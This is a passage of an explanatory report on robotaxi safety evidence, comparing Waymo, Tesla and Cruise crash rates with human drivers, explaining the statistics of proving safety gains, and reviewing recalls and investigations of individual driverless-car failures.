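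Waymo's 82% covers crashes in which somebody was reported hurt, while the institute's 68% covers every crash worth reporting to the police, including those that only damaged property. The institute's figure for injury crashes is 81%.

| Source and type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, all police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| IIHS, injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
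| Waymo, any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The two injury results agree even though the underlying rates differ by more than a factor of two. Waymo counts every alleged injury to anyone and raises the human total to allow for unreported crashes. The institute does not adjust the human total, but excludes Waymo crashes it judged too slight to report to the police, including some in which a person complained of pain but left the scene. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, multiplying the institute's human injury rate by 1.47 gives almost exactly Waymo's benchmark.

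In San Francisco, however, the same correction raises the institute's human rate only from 1.27 to 1.87 injury crashes per million miles, still far below Waymo's human benchmark of 6.71. The rest of the difference probably comes mostly from the benchmark's focus on dense city streets, though Teoh and colleagues also suspect a possible error in the region's official mileage for 2024. Against a benchmark of 1.87, Waymo's injury rate would still be lower, but by 64% instead of 90%, so the size of the San Francisco result clearly depends on the reweighting.

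Slower streets may explain some of the institute's result. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, although a quarter of the human records lacked a speed limit. Crashes at low speed injure people less often, but slow streets also tend to be crowded, with more chances to collide. Nobody has mileage by speed limit for both groups, so researchers cannot yet separate the two effects.

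The study is a preprint that relies on Waymo's mileage figures, and its authors have worked with Waymo staff on guidelines for such comparisons. Its sample is too small to give a reliable rate for some types of victim. It contains three reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, but the margin of error runs from a large reduction to a large increase. Waymo's figure of an 86% reduction in cyclist injury crashes is the better evidence because it is based on far more driving.

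### The mix of crashes

Researchers can study what kinds of crashes driverless cars have without knowing how many miles the cars drove. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of driverless crashes with that in a national sample of police-reported human crashes. This method includes companies that keep their mileage private, but it cannot show whether their cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

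If a type of crash makes up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, it has fallen by a larger proportion than the rest. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, ten of them involving a single vehicle. If driverless cars halve every type of crash, they have 50, five of them single-vehicle, and the share is still 10%. If they halve the other types but have only one single-vehicle crash, the share falls to one in 46.

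Jang found that two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn through oncoming traffic, had 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, and single-vehicle crashes had 0.19 to 0.56 times. The ranges come from different rules for deciding which crashes were serious enough to count. Both results fit Waymo's large reductions at junctions and in single-vehicle crashes.

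An earlier study seems to contradict this result. In 2024, Abdel-Aty and Ding matched accidents involving automated vehicles with accidents involving human-driven vehicles in similar conditions. They found that automated vehicles were about twice as likely to have an accident while turning and about five times as likely at dawn or dusk. However, their data combined driverless cars with cars using driver-assistance systems, and they did not separate turns across traffic from other turns. Jang did not try to reconcile the two results.

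There are also reasons for caution about Jang's study, a preprint by a single author who used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the written crash descriptions into types. The model agreed with the reports' coded fields on crash type 74% of the time. It tended to overcount single-vehicle crashes, so its mistakes cannot explain the result for those crashes. The result for turning crashes is less certain because the coded fields do not identify them, so Jang could not directly measure the model's accuracy on them.

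The companies write the descriptions, and the model's classifications tended to reflect their point of view. The model identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the coded fields showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. Jang therefore used the coded fields to study rear-end crashes. Every such crash between two human drivers has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so the ratio of striking to struck is one for human drivers. For driverless cars the ratio was 0.121, meaning they hit the vehicle ahead in about 12 crashes for every 100 in which another vehicle hit them from behind.

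The institute's data do not suggest that Waymo's cars have a low ratio because they brake too sharply and get hit more often. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, although with 13 crashes there may be no true reduction.

Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes in Jang's comparison, so the findings are mostly about one company. Without Waymo, the rear-end ratio is 0.143, but the margin of error runs from zero to 0.45. Researchers who select driverless crashes by operator type can exclude the other companies by accident. Waymo enters "none" as the operator type in its driverless reports, while Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped driverless operation in 2023, entered a remote operator. Selecting "none" gives 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

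Injuries are hard to compare because about half of the driverless cars in these crashes were empty, while a human-driven car always has someone in it. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, against 66% of human crashes. Among crashes of driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, which narrows the gap from 37.5 percentage points to 21.8. If trips with and without passengers are otherwise similar, empty cars explain about 42% of the original gap.

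The 42% figure concerns how often a crash hurts someone, not how often crashes happen, so it does not erase 42% of Waymo's safety advantage. Applied roughly to the institute's data, it would raise Waymo's injury rate from 0.28 to about 0.44 per million miles, still 71% below the human rate. Airbag data provide a further check because Waymo says its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes.

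An empty car that hits a wall injures fewer people than an occupied one, so part of this bias is a real benefit. But empty cars also add traffic. By Waymo's figures, replacing a million miles of human driving avoids about 3.1 injury crashes, while driving a million extra miles adds 0.67. The fleet could drive more than four extra miles for each mile it replaced before the total number of injury crashes rose.

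### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with human safety monitors in the cars. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) takes its count from Tesla's reports to NHTSA. Fortune (2026) divided the 14 crashes by an estimated 800,000 miles and got one every 57,000 miles. It compared this with two figures for human drivers, Tesla's of one minor collision every 229,000 miles and NHTSA's of one crash every 500,000 miles. The robotaxis crashed about four times as often as people by Tesla's figure and more than eight times as often by NHTSA's.

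The factor of eight is probably too high. Its human benchmark of one crash every 500,000 miles is two per million, close to the national figure that counts collisions instead of vehicles. Using 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles lowers the factor to about five. This still compares all the crashes Tesla had to report with only the human crashes reported to police, a mismatch that would also have made Waymo look worse than human drivers.

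Comparing one company's unfiltered reports with another's avoids some of that problem. Tesla's early rate was 17.5 crashes per million miles, more than twice the 7.4 for Waymo's driverless cars before the institute removed the minor crashes. Most of Tesla's reports also fell under the stricter damage threshold of June 2025, which should have lowered its count. But Tesla's rate is based on only 14 crashes and an estimated mileage, and the two companies' cars may have driven on different kinds of street. The monitors could also have prevented some crashes, so Tesla's rate might have been higher without them.

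Tesla's later figures look better but are no easier to interpret. In July 2026, the company claimed more than 380,000 miles without a person supervising, according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). Human drivers would have had only about one injury crash over that distance at the rate in Waymo's Austin benchmark. In October, Tesla reported no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles since January. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* notes that this total excludes miles driven with monitors. Tesla's 43 robotaxi crash reports include crashes with monitors, so dividing 43 by 3.11 million would not give a valid rate.

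Those 43 reports are up from 22 in July. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph, and none happened on a highway. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, argues that crashes have been rising faster than miles driven. That would be a bad sign if the reports were comparable over time, but they aren't, because the fleet is expanding to new places and removing monitors.

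Crash counts can easily mix driverless cars with cars that have a person monitoring or driving, as they do for the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, gives eight crashes in the first two months of service. According to AutoGuide, four involved the robotaxi service, at 5 mph or less and without injuries, and one of those cars had a monitor aboard. The other four involved test cars with human drivers, and included a collision at 53 mph and both crashes that caused injuries. Tesla withheld its descriptions of those four, so outsiders cannot tell what the software did.

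Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* argues that only large driverless services show how safe a system is, because safety drivers can intervene and a company can choose easy routes. At the Austin benchmark, human drivers would have had about ten injury crashes over Tesla's 3.11 million miles, and Waymo's cars about two. A record of zero injury crashes is encouraging if Tesla drives on comparable streets, but it cannot yet show whether its cars are as safe as Waymo's.

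## How much driving it takes to prove a safety gain

The rarer a type of accident is, the more miles a fleet must drive to prove a safety gain. Injury crashes are common enough for a few million miles to be informative. Fatal crashes are so rare that Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are not enough to show whether its cars are involved in fewer of them than human drivers.

### The rule of three

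Suppose a robot averages λ accidents per mile, and every mile carries the same small risk regardless of what happened before it. The chance of driving one mile without an accident is 1 − λ, so the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is almost exactly exp(−λn) for small λ.

To show with 95% confidence that its true accident rate is below λ per mile, a robot must drive n miles without an accident, where n is large enough that a robot with rate λ would have only a 5% chance of doing so. That chance is exp(−λn), which equals 0.05 when λn is about 3.0, so n is about 3/λ. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Equivalently, n miles without an accident support a claim that the rate is below about 3/n.

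NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the rule of three requires 273 million miles without a death. The best-known version of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research institute. They used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles, which would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

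The required distance increases as the death rate from human driving falls. Kalra and Paddock note that the rate was 1.73 in 1994, and they expected better vehicles to keep lowering it. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the distance to 303 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for January to June, or 268 million miles. The council and NHTSA count deaths by different rules, so the two figures do not show a trend.

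### Why a small gain takes billions of miles

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because one death spoils the clean record. Once deaths have occurred, researchers have to show that there were fewer than human drivers would have caused, by a margin too wide for luck. If the robot's true rate is a fraction A below the human rate λ, the distance needed is roughly

n = (1 − A) × z² / (A² × λ)

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. For a 20% improvement on the 2013 rate, this gives 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the robot about 43. Random variation in a count of 43 is about 6.6 in either direction (its square root), so the gap of 11 is only just wide enough.

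A robot with a true 20% advantage would pass the test only half the time. Kalra and Paddock raise z to 2.487 to give it an 80% chance of passing, which increases the required distance to 11 billion miles. Smaller gains take far more driving to prove because the formula divides by the square of A, the size of the improvement. A 5% improvement needs 215 billion miles.

They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release, which is still true. But they assumed a fleet of 100 cars covering 22 million miles a year. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles by the end of March, and its fleet added about 50 million in the following three months while carrying paying passengers. Even at that pace, driving 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

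Larger gains take less driving to prove. A fleet that cut the death rate by 80% would have an 87% chance of recording no more than two deaths in 570 million miles, which would show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human rate. Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027. Because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 161 million miles would be enough to detect even a 20% improvement in the injury rate, and Waymo has already driven farther than that.

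### Waymo's serious injuries

Waymo's published percentages work out to three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected at the human benchmark rate. Three is few enough that a fleet whose true average over this distance was two or six could easily have had that many by chance.

An exact Poisson interval gives the range of averages that fit the count reasonably well, here 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. A fleet averaging 0.6 would have three or more crashes only 2.5% of the time, and one averaging 8.8 would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both averages by 58 puts Waymo's rate between 1% and 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%.

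This treats the benchmark as exact. Chance hardly affects it, because people drive so much. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives 222 billion human miles for the Insurance Institute's comparison. Waymo varied the human mileage in a calculation with its airbag data and found that raising it above 100 million miles barely changed the interval.

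A mistake in how Waymo builds the human benchmark would matter more, but the benchmark would have to be 6.6 times too high before the interval included no improvement. The count of three serious crashes could also rise, because Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious and lists a crash as "unknown" until it gets the report. Two more would change the interval to a reduction of 80% to 97%.

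The evidence for single cities is much weaker. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in three areas because it had none there. The rule of three estimates how high the true crash rate in each area could plausibly be despite the absence of crashes.

| Area | Crashes predicted by the benchmark | Chance of none at the human rate | Reduction supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
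| Los Angeles | 10.1 | 0.004% | At least 70% |
| Austin | 3.6 | 3% | At least 16% |
| Atlanta | 1.9 | 15% | None |

Human drivers covering Waymo's Atlanta mileage would have about a one in seven chance of the same perfect record.

### Waymo's deaths

At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Public sources record at least two fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars over that distance, regardless of fault. A law firm's *Waymo Crash Data* lists one in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. Tucson.com's *Data* (2026) describes another in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and an oncoming car hit him and drove away. Waymo's serious-injury category includes deaths, so these two crashes are probably among the three in it.

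The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of two deaths is 0.24 to 7.2. Three deaths would be expected at the human rate, so Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 92% lower to 2.4 times as high.

The comparison is also rough. The national rate covers all roads, including freeways, and counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes, so the right human figure may be higher than three. Local differences could raise or lower it. Even if it were five, the interval would still include the possibility of no improvement.

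Further deaths will narrow the range. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports one in Dallas in August, after the period covered by the latest mileage figures and outside their five areas. Police said another car had struck the man first and thrown him into the Waymo. Cases like this are a reason to count crashes regardless of fault, because the human figures also include drivers who could not have avoided the crash.

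### Why past miles may not predict future ones

All these calculations assume that the accident rate stays constant and that one crash doesn't make another more likely. Both assumptions can be false for a robotaxi fleet.

The crash rate can change with each software release. Jang points out in his paper on insurance pricing that the population of human drivers changes gradually, while a release can alter every car's behaviour at once. Waymo pools all its releases and argues that splitting them up would leave too few miles to detect a difference. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a release runs for six weeks at 4 million miles a week. Human drivers would have about five serious-injury crashes over that distance, so even if the release had none, that would show only that it was at least 40% safer than human drivers.

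A software update may not fix the problem it was meant to fix. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its ...*, NHTSA is examining 2,895 cars because most of the reported incidents with stopped school buses happened after Waymo said it had fully installed the fix.

Safety in new places is a separate question, because millions of miles on Phoenix's surface streets cannot show how the same cars handle snow or freeway construction zones.

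A fault shared by many cars can make them crash at the same time. Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* describes clusters of Waymo cars stopped at junctions during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Koopman and Widen had warned about this kind of mass failure. The cars did not crash, but a fault that made hundreds of them keep driving would be far more dangerous.

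Suppose a fleet has a one in 20 chance each year of a fault that causes 60 serious crashes in a day, which is an average of three crashes a year. The fleet has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of driving for five years without the fault occurring, however many cars it runs. If it drives a billion miles in that time without such a crash, the rule of three gives an upper limit of three crashes per billion miles, when the true average is 15. Running more cars doesn't solve this, because they all share the fault and their extra miles are not independent tests of it.

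### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference uses what engineers knew before the fleet started driving, which the rule of three leaves out. An assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible accident rates, and updates it with the driving record. But nobody can justify a complete prior for a new kind of robot, and an optimistic one could produce almost any answer.

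Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for safety-critical software, and Zhao and colleagues later applied it to driverless cars. In this method, an assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the robot's death rate is at most half the human rate. Many prior distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

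For a record without deaths, the worst prior has two points. It puts the 90% at exactly half the human rate, the least impressive value the assessor allowed. The other 10% goes just above the human rate, where a robot that fails the test is hardest to distinguish from one that passes. Let θ be the initial confidence, a the rate the assessor believes in and b the human rate. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the robot beats the human rate is

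θ × exp(−an) / [θ × exp(−an) + (1 − θ) × exp(−bn)]

With the 2025 death rate, raising the confidence from 90% to 95% takes 136 million miles without a death, half what the rule of three requires. An assessor who begins at 50% needs 535 million miles to reach 95%, about twice what the rule requires. The driving record can therefore be shorter if the engineering evidence is strong, but the assessor has to defend the initial belief, because the result depends on it. If the assessor believes only that the robot matches the human rate (a = b), the exponentials cancel and no amount of driving without a death raises the confidence.

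Under this method, a single death can reduce confidence to zero, because the worst prior could put the whole 90% on a robot that never kills, which the death rules out. The assessor must therefore also state a lowest plausible death rate. If that is a tenth of the human rate, two deaths in 271.3 million miles reduce the initial 90% to about 57%, because the worst prior now puts the 90% on a robot so safe that two deaths would be surprising. Few engineers would hold that belief, so critics can reasonably say that the method makes the robot look worse than the evidence does.

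The calculation also keeps the assumption of a constant rate. A cautious prior doesn't help if the software or the streets change afterwards.

### Discounting miles from other cities

Jang's 2026 proposal deals with that change directly. Insurers often have to set a price for a customer with a short record, so they mix the customer's own accident rate with the average for similar customers. The weight on the customer's own rate is called its credibility. In the simplest version of Jang's model, a city with N crashes has the credibility

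Z = Nτ² / (Nτ² + 1)

where τ measures how much accident rates differ between cities. If τ is 0.5, a city with four crashes gets a weight of 0.5, and one with 36 crashes gets 0.9. The rest of the weight goes to the average of all the cities.

The full model gives less weight to driving experience from dissimilar cities. It divides cities into cells about 460 metres across and uses maps, census data and human crash records to estimate which cells are alike. Data from downtown Phoenix may therefore help an insurer assess risk in downtown Austin more than in the Phoenix suburbs. The model also has separate terms for each software version and for each combination of version and city, since software that works well in Phoenix might do worse in San Francisco.

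Jang tested the method on 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities. The credibility weights ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so even with that much driving, more than half of each city's estimate came from outside its own data. Sharing information between cities predicted crashes much better than treating each city alone. But Jang calculates that it would take about twelve cities to detect an advantage from the learned measure of similarity, so that part of the proposal is still unproven.

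A deeper weakness is that the model learns to treat places as similar when human drivers crash there at similar rates. Two districts could be equally dangerous for people, while one has lane markings or roadworks that confuse a robot.

### Situations nobody has seen yet

A fleet's driving record can be used to estimate how often the fleet will meet new kinds of situations. The mathematician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, which he credited to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds of situation seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. The result is the approximate chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind.

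Suppose a fleet logs 1,000 objects lying in its lane. There are 700 cones, 200 cardboard boxes, 80 pieces of tyre, six ladders and six mattresses. The other eight, including a sofa and a kayak, are all different. The chance that the next object is of a new kind is about 8/1,000, or 0.8%. If the fleet meets an object every 1,000 miles, it will meet a new kind about every 125,000 miles.

Eight of the 1,000 objects in the log have no other of their kind among the remaining 999, so 0.8% of the encounters were new compared with all the rest. The next encounter should have about the same chance of being new, provided the fleet keeps driving in similar places.

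How often a car meets a new kind of object depends on how the kinds are defined. Counting sofas of different colours as separate kinds would raise the frequency without making the road more dangerous. The frequency also doesn't measure how well the car handles new objects. A car that brakes for any solid object will stop for a kayak without identifying it.

Engineers usually improve robots by driving, finding failures and fixing them. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Koopman used the frequency of new situations to argue that this method may stop being effective before the robot is safe enough. A distribution has a heavy tail when very rare kinds of event together make up a large share of the total.

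In two imaginary worlds, a fleet initially meets a dangerous surprise every million miles. The first world has ten kinds of surprise, each appearing every 10 million miles. After 100 million miles, engineers have almost certainly seen and fixed all ten, and the danger is nearly gone. The second world has 100,000 kinds, each appearing every 100 billion miles. After 100 million miles, engineers have fixed about 100 surprises, nearly all of different kinds. This removes only 0.1% of the danger, so the fleet still meets a surprise about every million miles.

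The Good–Turing estimate can distinguish these worlds. If almost every surprise in a fleet's log is the first of its kind, the fleet is probably in the second world. A company would also have to log surprises that ended harmlessly, because there are too few crashes to use alone.

Koopman's argument would be weaker if a fleet met new kinds of dangerous surprise steadily less often as it drove more miles in the same area. It would also be weaker if fixes generalised, so that training a car on sofas also taught it to avoid wardrobes. The argument would matter less if most rare surprises were harmless, or if the car could recognise that something was wrong and stop safely.

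Waymo's record offers limited evidence on how much rare surprises matter. Its airbag crash rate roughly halved between its first 71 million miles and the next 200 million, which would be unlikely if unfixable surprises caused most of those crashes. But the improvement may have come from handling common situations better, without any progress on rare ones. Waymo's injury rate is low even when it includes crashes caused by rare surprises, so these cannot yet have caused many injury crashes on the streets where it drives. They could still cause most deaths, but the record is too short to tell.

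## Investigations of individual failures

Investigations of single accidents and near misses show how a robot can have accidents that a person would not. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents but cannot order changes. NHTSA looks for safety defects and can require a recall. A company that recalls its cars must file a report describing the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy. Waymo's reports are the most detailed source on its failures, though Waymo writes them itself.

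The failures fall into four types, and one accident can involve several. Misperception means that the software identifies the situation incorrectly. A missing rule means that it identifies the situation correctly but has no suitable response or gives another aim priority. Lost context means that it has discarded information it still needs. A wrong recovery action is a harmful attempt to deal with a problem, such as pulling over when the car should stay still.

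### Information the software discarded

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph and had ample room to stop. The software then switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle.

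Each time the software changed Herzberg's label, it stopped using her earlier positions. If a sensor places a pedestrian 7 metres to the side of the car's path and, half a second later, 6.3 metres away, she is moving towards the path at 1.4 metres per second and will reach it in 4.5 seconds. Without the first position, the software can't calculate her speed or direction and has to predict her movement from the label. Uber's software predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a bicycle would continue along its lane. Neither prediction placed Herzberg in the car's path until it was too late.

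Two design decisions made this worse. Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing a road away from a marked crossing. They had also programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking, to keep false alarms from causing sudden stops. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, and the pause used up nearly all of it. The car hit her at 39 mph. The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause, but an attentive driver would only have compensated for these faults.

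Uber then removed the pause and changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. In a simulation of the crash, the new version began braking about four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber sold the project in 2020, so there is little evidence of how well the changes worked on real roads.

Waymo's software lost a different kind of information eight years later. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, the company told NHTSA that on 8 May 2026 a car stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, after an officer signalled it to. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

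A crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) probably describes the same collision, although the day is redacted. According to the report, the crash happened in Austin while the Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph, after an officer had directed the other driver into the junction. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars needed towing. Waymo wrote in this report that its car stopped and then proceeded "after cross traffic cleared", but did not mention any signal to the car. If the two accounts describe the same crash, a reader of the first account would probably have taken it for an ordinary misjudged gap.

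The obvious repair is to store the officer's instruction until another signal cancels it. Engineers must also decide what the car should do if the officer leaves without giving one, since a car that follows the instruction indefinitely will block the junction. Waymo finished installing its update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. That was six months after the crash, and it is too early to tell whether the update works.

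### A harmful attempt to pull over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. The software was designed to leave the traffic lane after a minor side collision, which is usually sensible because a stationary car can cause another crash. A camera on the side of the car had captured the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking.

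The first impact may have been hard for anyone to avoid. The dragging was an entirely new risk, because the car had already stopped. It began with a perception error, which caused harm through a recovery action that relied on the software having correctly identified what the car had hit.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stationary after this kind of collision. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise never returned to large-scale driverless service, so the software change was never properly tested.

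### School buses and a conflict between two rules

Waymo has issued at least eight recalls of its driving software. The last column classifies the published accounts by type, though some accounts could fit more than one.

| Recall | Cars covered | What the cars did | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Hit a pickup truck on tow | Misperception |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole | Misperception |
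| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Misperception |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses | Missing rule |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove into flood water | Missing rule |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Misperception, missing rule or both |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Unclear |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off against an officer's signal | Lost context |

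The school-bus recall resulted from two pieces of software that were reasonable on their own but combined badly. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The company told NHTSA in its filing that this feature caused the problem only after the release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. A car waiting for a stopped school bus could then classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. The software had no rule that gave waiting for the children priority over making room for the bus.

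Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that its cars were passing buses more often. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. It attributed 12 traffic citations to the fault and said it had caused no collisions.

Other early evidence suggested that this was not the whole problem. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter that listed 19 illegal passings in Austin alone. Some of those may have had another cause or not led to a citation. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district counted at least five violations after Waymo assured it that a fix was in place.

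NHTSA opened its inquiry into the recall in November 2026, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Most incidents came after the remedy, so the problem continued, but the correction may still have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while about a year has passed since the correction and the fleet has grown. Most incidents could therefore have come after the correction even if the number of passings per mile fell sharply. The correction may also have worked for cars that stopped and then moved off, but not for cars that never stopped.

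Surveys of bus drivers by a national association of school transport officials imply that people illegally pass school buses about 40 million times in a school year. Americans drive 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is about 12 illegal passings per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would commit 19 in roughly 1.5 million miles. Waymo's cars probably drove at least that far in Austin during the months the letter covers, so they may have passed buses illegally no more often than people do.

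This comparison is rough because the surveys rely on one day's count and the number of miles matters less than the number of stopped buses a driver meets. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed human rates of illegal passing before deciding on the recall, but the company did not include them in its filing.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the incident in San Antonio. Waymo told NHTSA that the car had detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at a lower speed.

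A car can slow down and keep driving through a shallow puddle, but it should not do so in deep water, and depth is hard to judge from the surface. People also make the mistake of driving into deep water. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, more than half of the country's flood drownings happen when someone drives into hazardous water. Engineers could prevent this mistake in a self-driving car by making it stop whenever the depth is uncertain.

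Waymo responded the same day with weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This narrowed the cars' operational design domain but did not correct their response to water. NHTSA recorded that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required it to submit an amended report. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Either the April restrictions had missed some fast roads or the problem also affected slower streets, which the restrictions did not cover.

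### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began driverless service on California's freeways in November 2025. In 2026, its cars repeatedly entered construction zones or closed lanes, and two rounds of corrections did not end the problem.

| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into construction zones in Phoenix | Temporary freeway limits, then better handling of closures |
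| 18 May | Seven entries in the San Francisco Bay Area | Freeway pause, then a software update in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Third correction still in development |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents | Nationwide freeway halt and a second recall |

Elliot Slade gave CBS News a passenger's account of the May incidents. He said his car drove past construction signs and flashing lights in San Francisco and "sped up" as police pursued it. It eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

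The June update was meant to improve how the cars recognise construction zones and to give those zones priority over other freeway hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might already be inside one. Waymo told NHTSA that it had begun resuming freeway driving on 25 June and that every driverless car had the update by 29 June. For cars that entered a zone anyway, the company had also made more remote assistance available, in which a person advises the car from a distance.

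On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car encountered a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, often so that crews can clear debris or a crash ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo car tried to overtake. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

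The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the ban will last until the company shows it has corrected the faults. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in its other markets. The company may still test on freeways outside California with human safety drivers, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Waymo filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November and was still working on a remedy at the end of the month.

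Waymo pointed out that none of the recent incidents had caused a collision or an injury, but so few incidents provide only weak reassurance. If each entry into a closed lane had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of 11 entries without one. The true collision risk is probably much lower, since the cars can detect and avoid people and machinery. But the workers in a closed lane are on foot and have arranged their work assuming that no traffic will come through.

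The ban also has a downside that is hard to measure. Some passengers will now travel the same freeways with human drivers, and others will take robotaxis on surface streets, where crashes are usually more common. Without a separate freeway crash rate for Waymo, outsiders cannot calculate whether the ban reduces total harm. The DMV acted because incidents recurred in November, after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections.

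### A child in Santa Monica

An injury does not always mean that the robot was at fault. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The child suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

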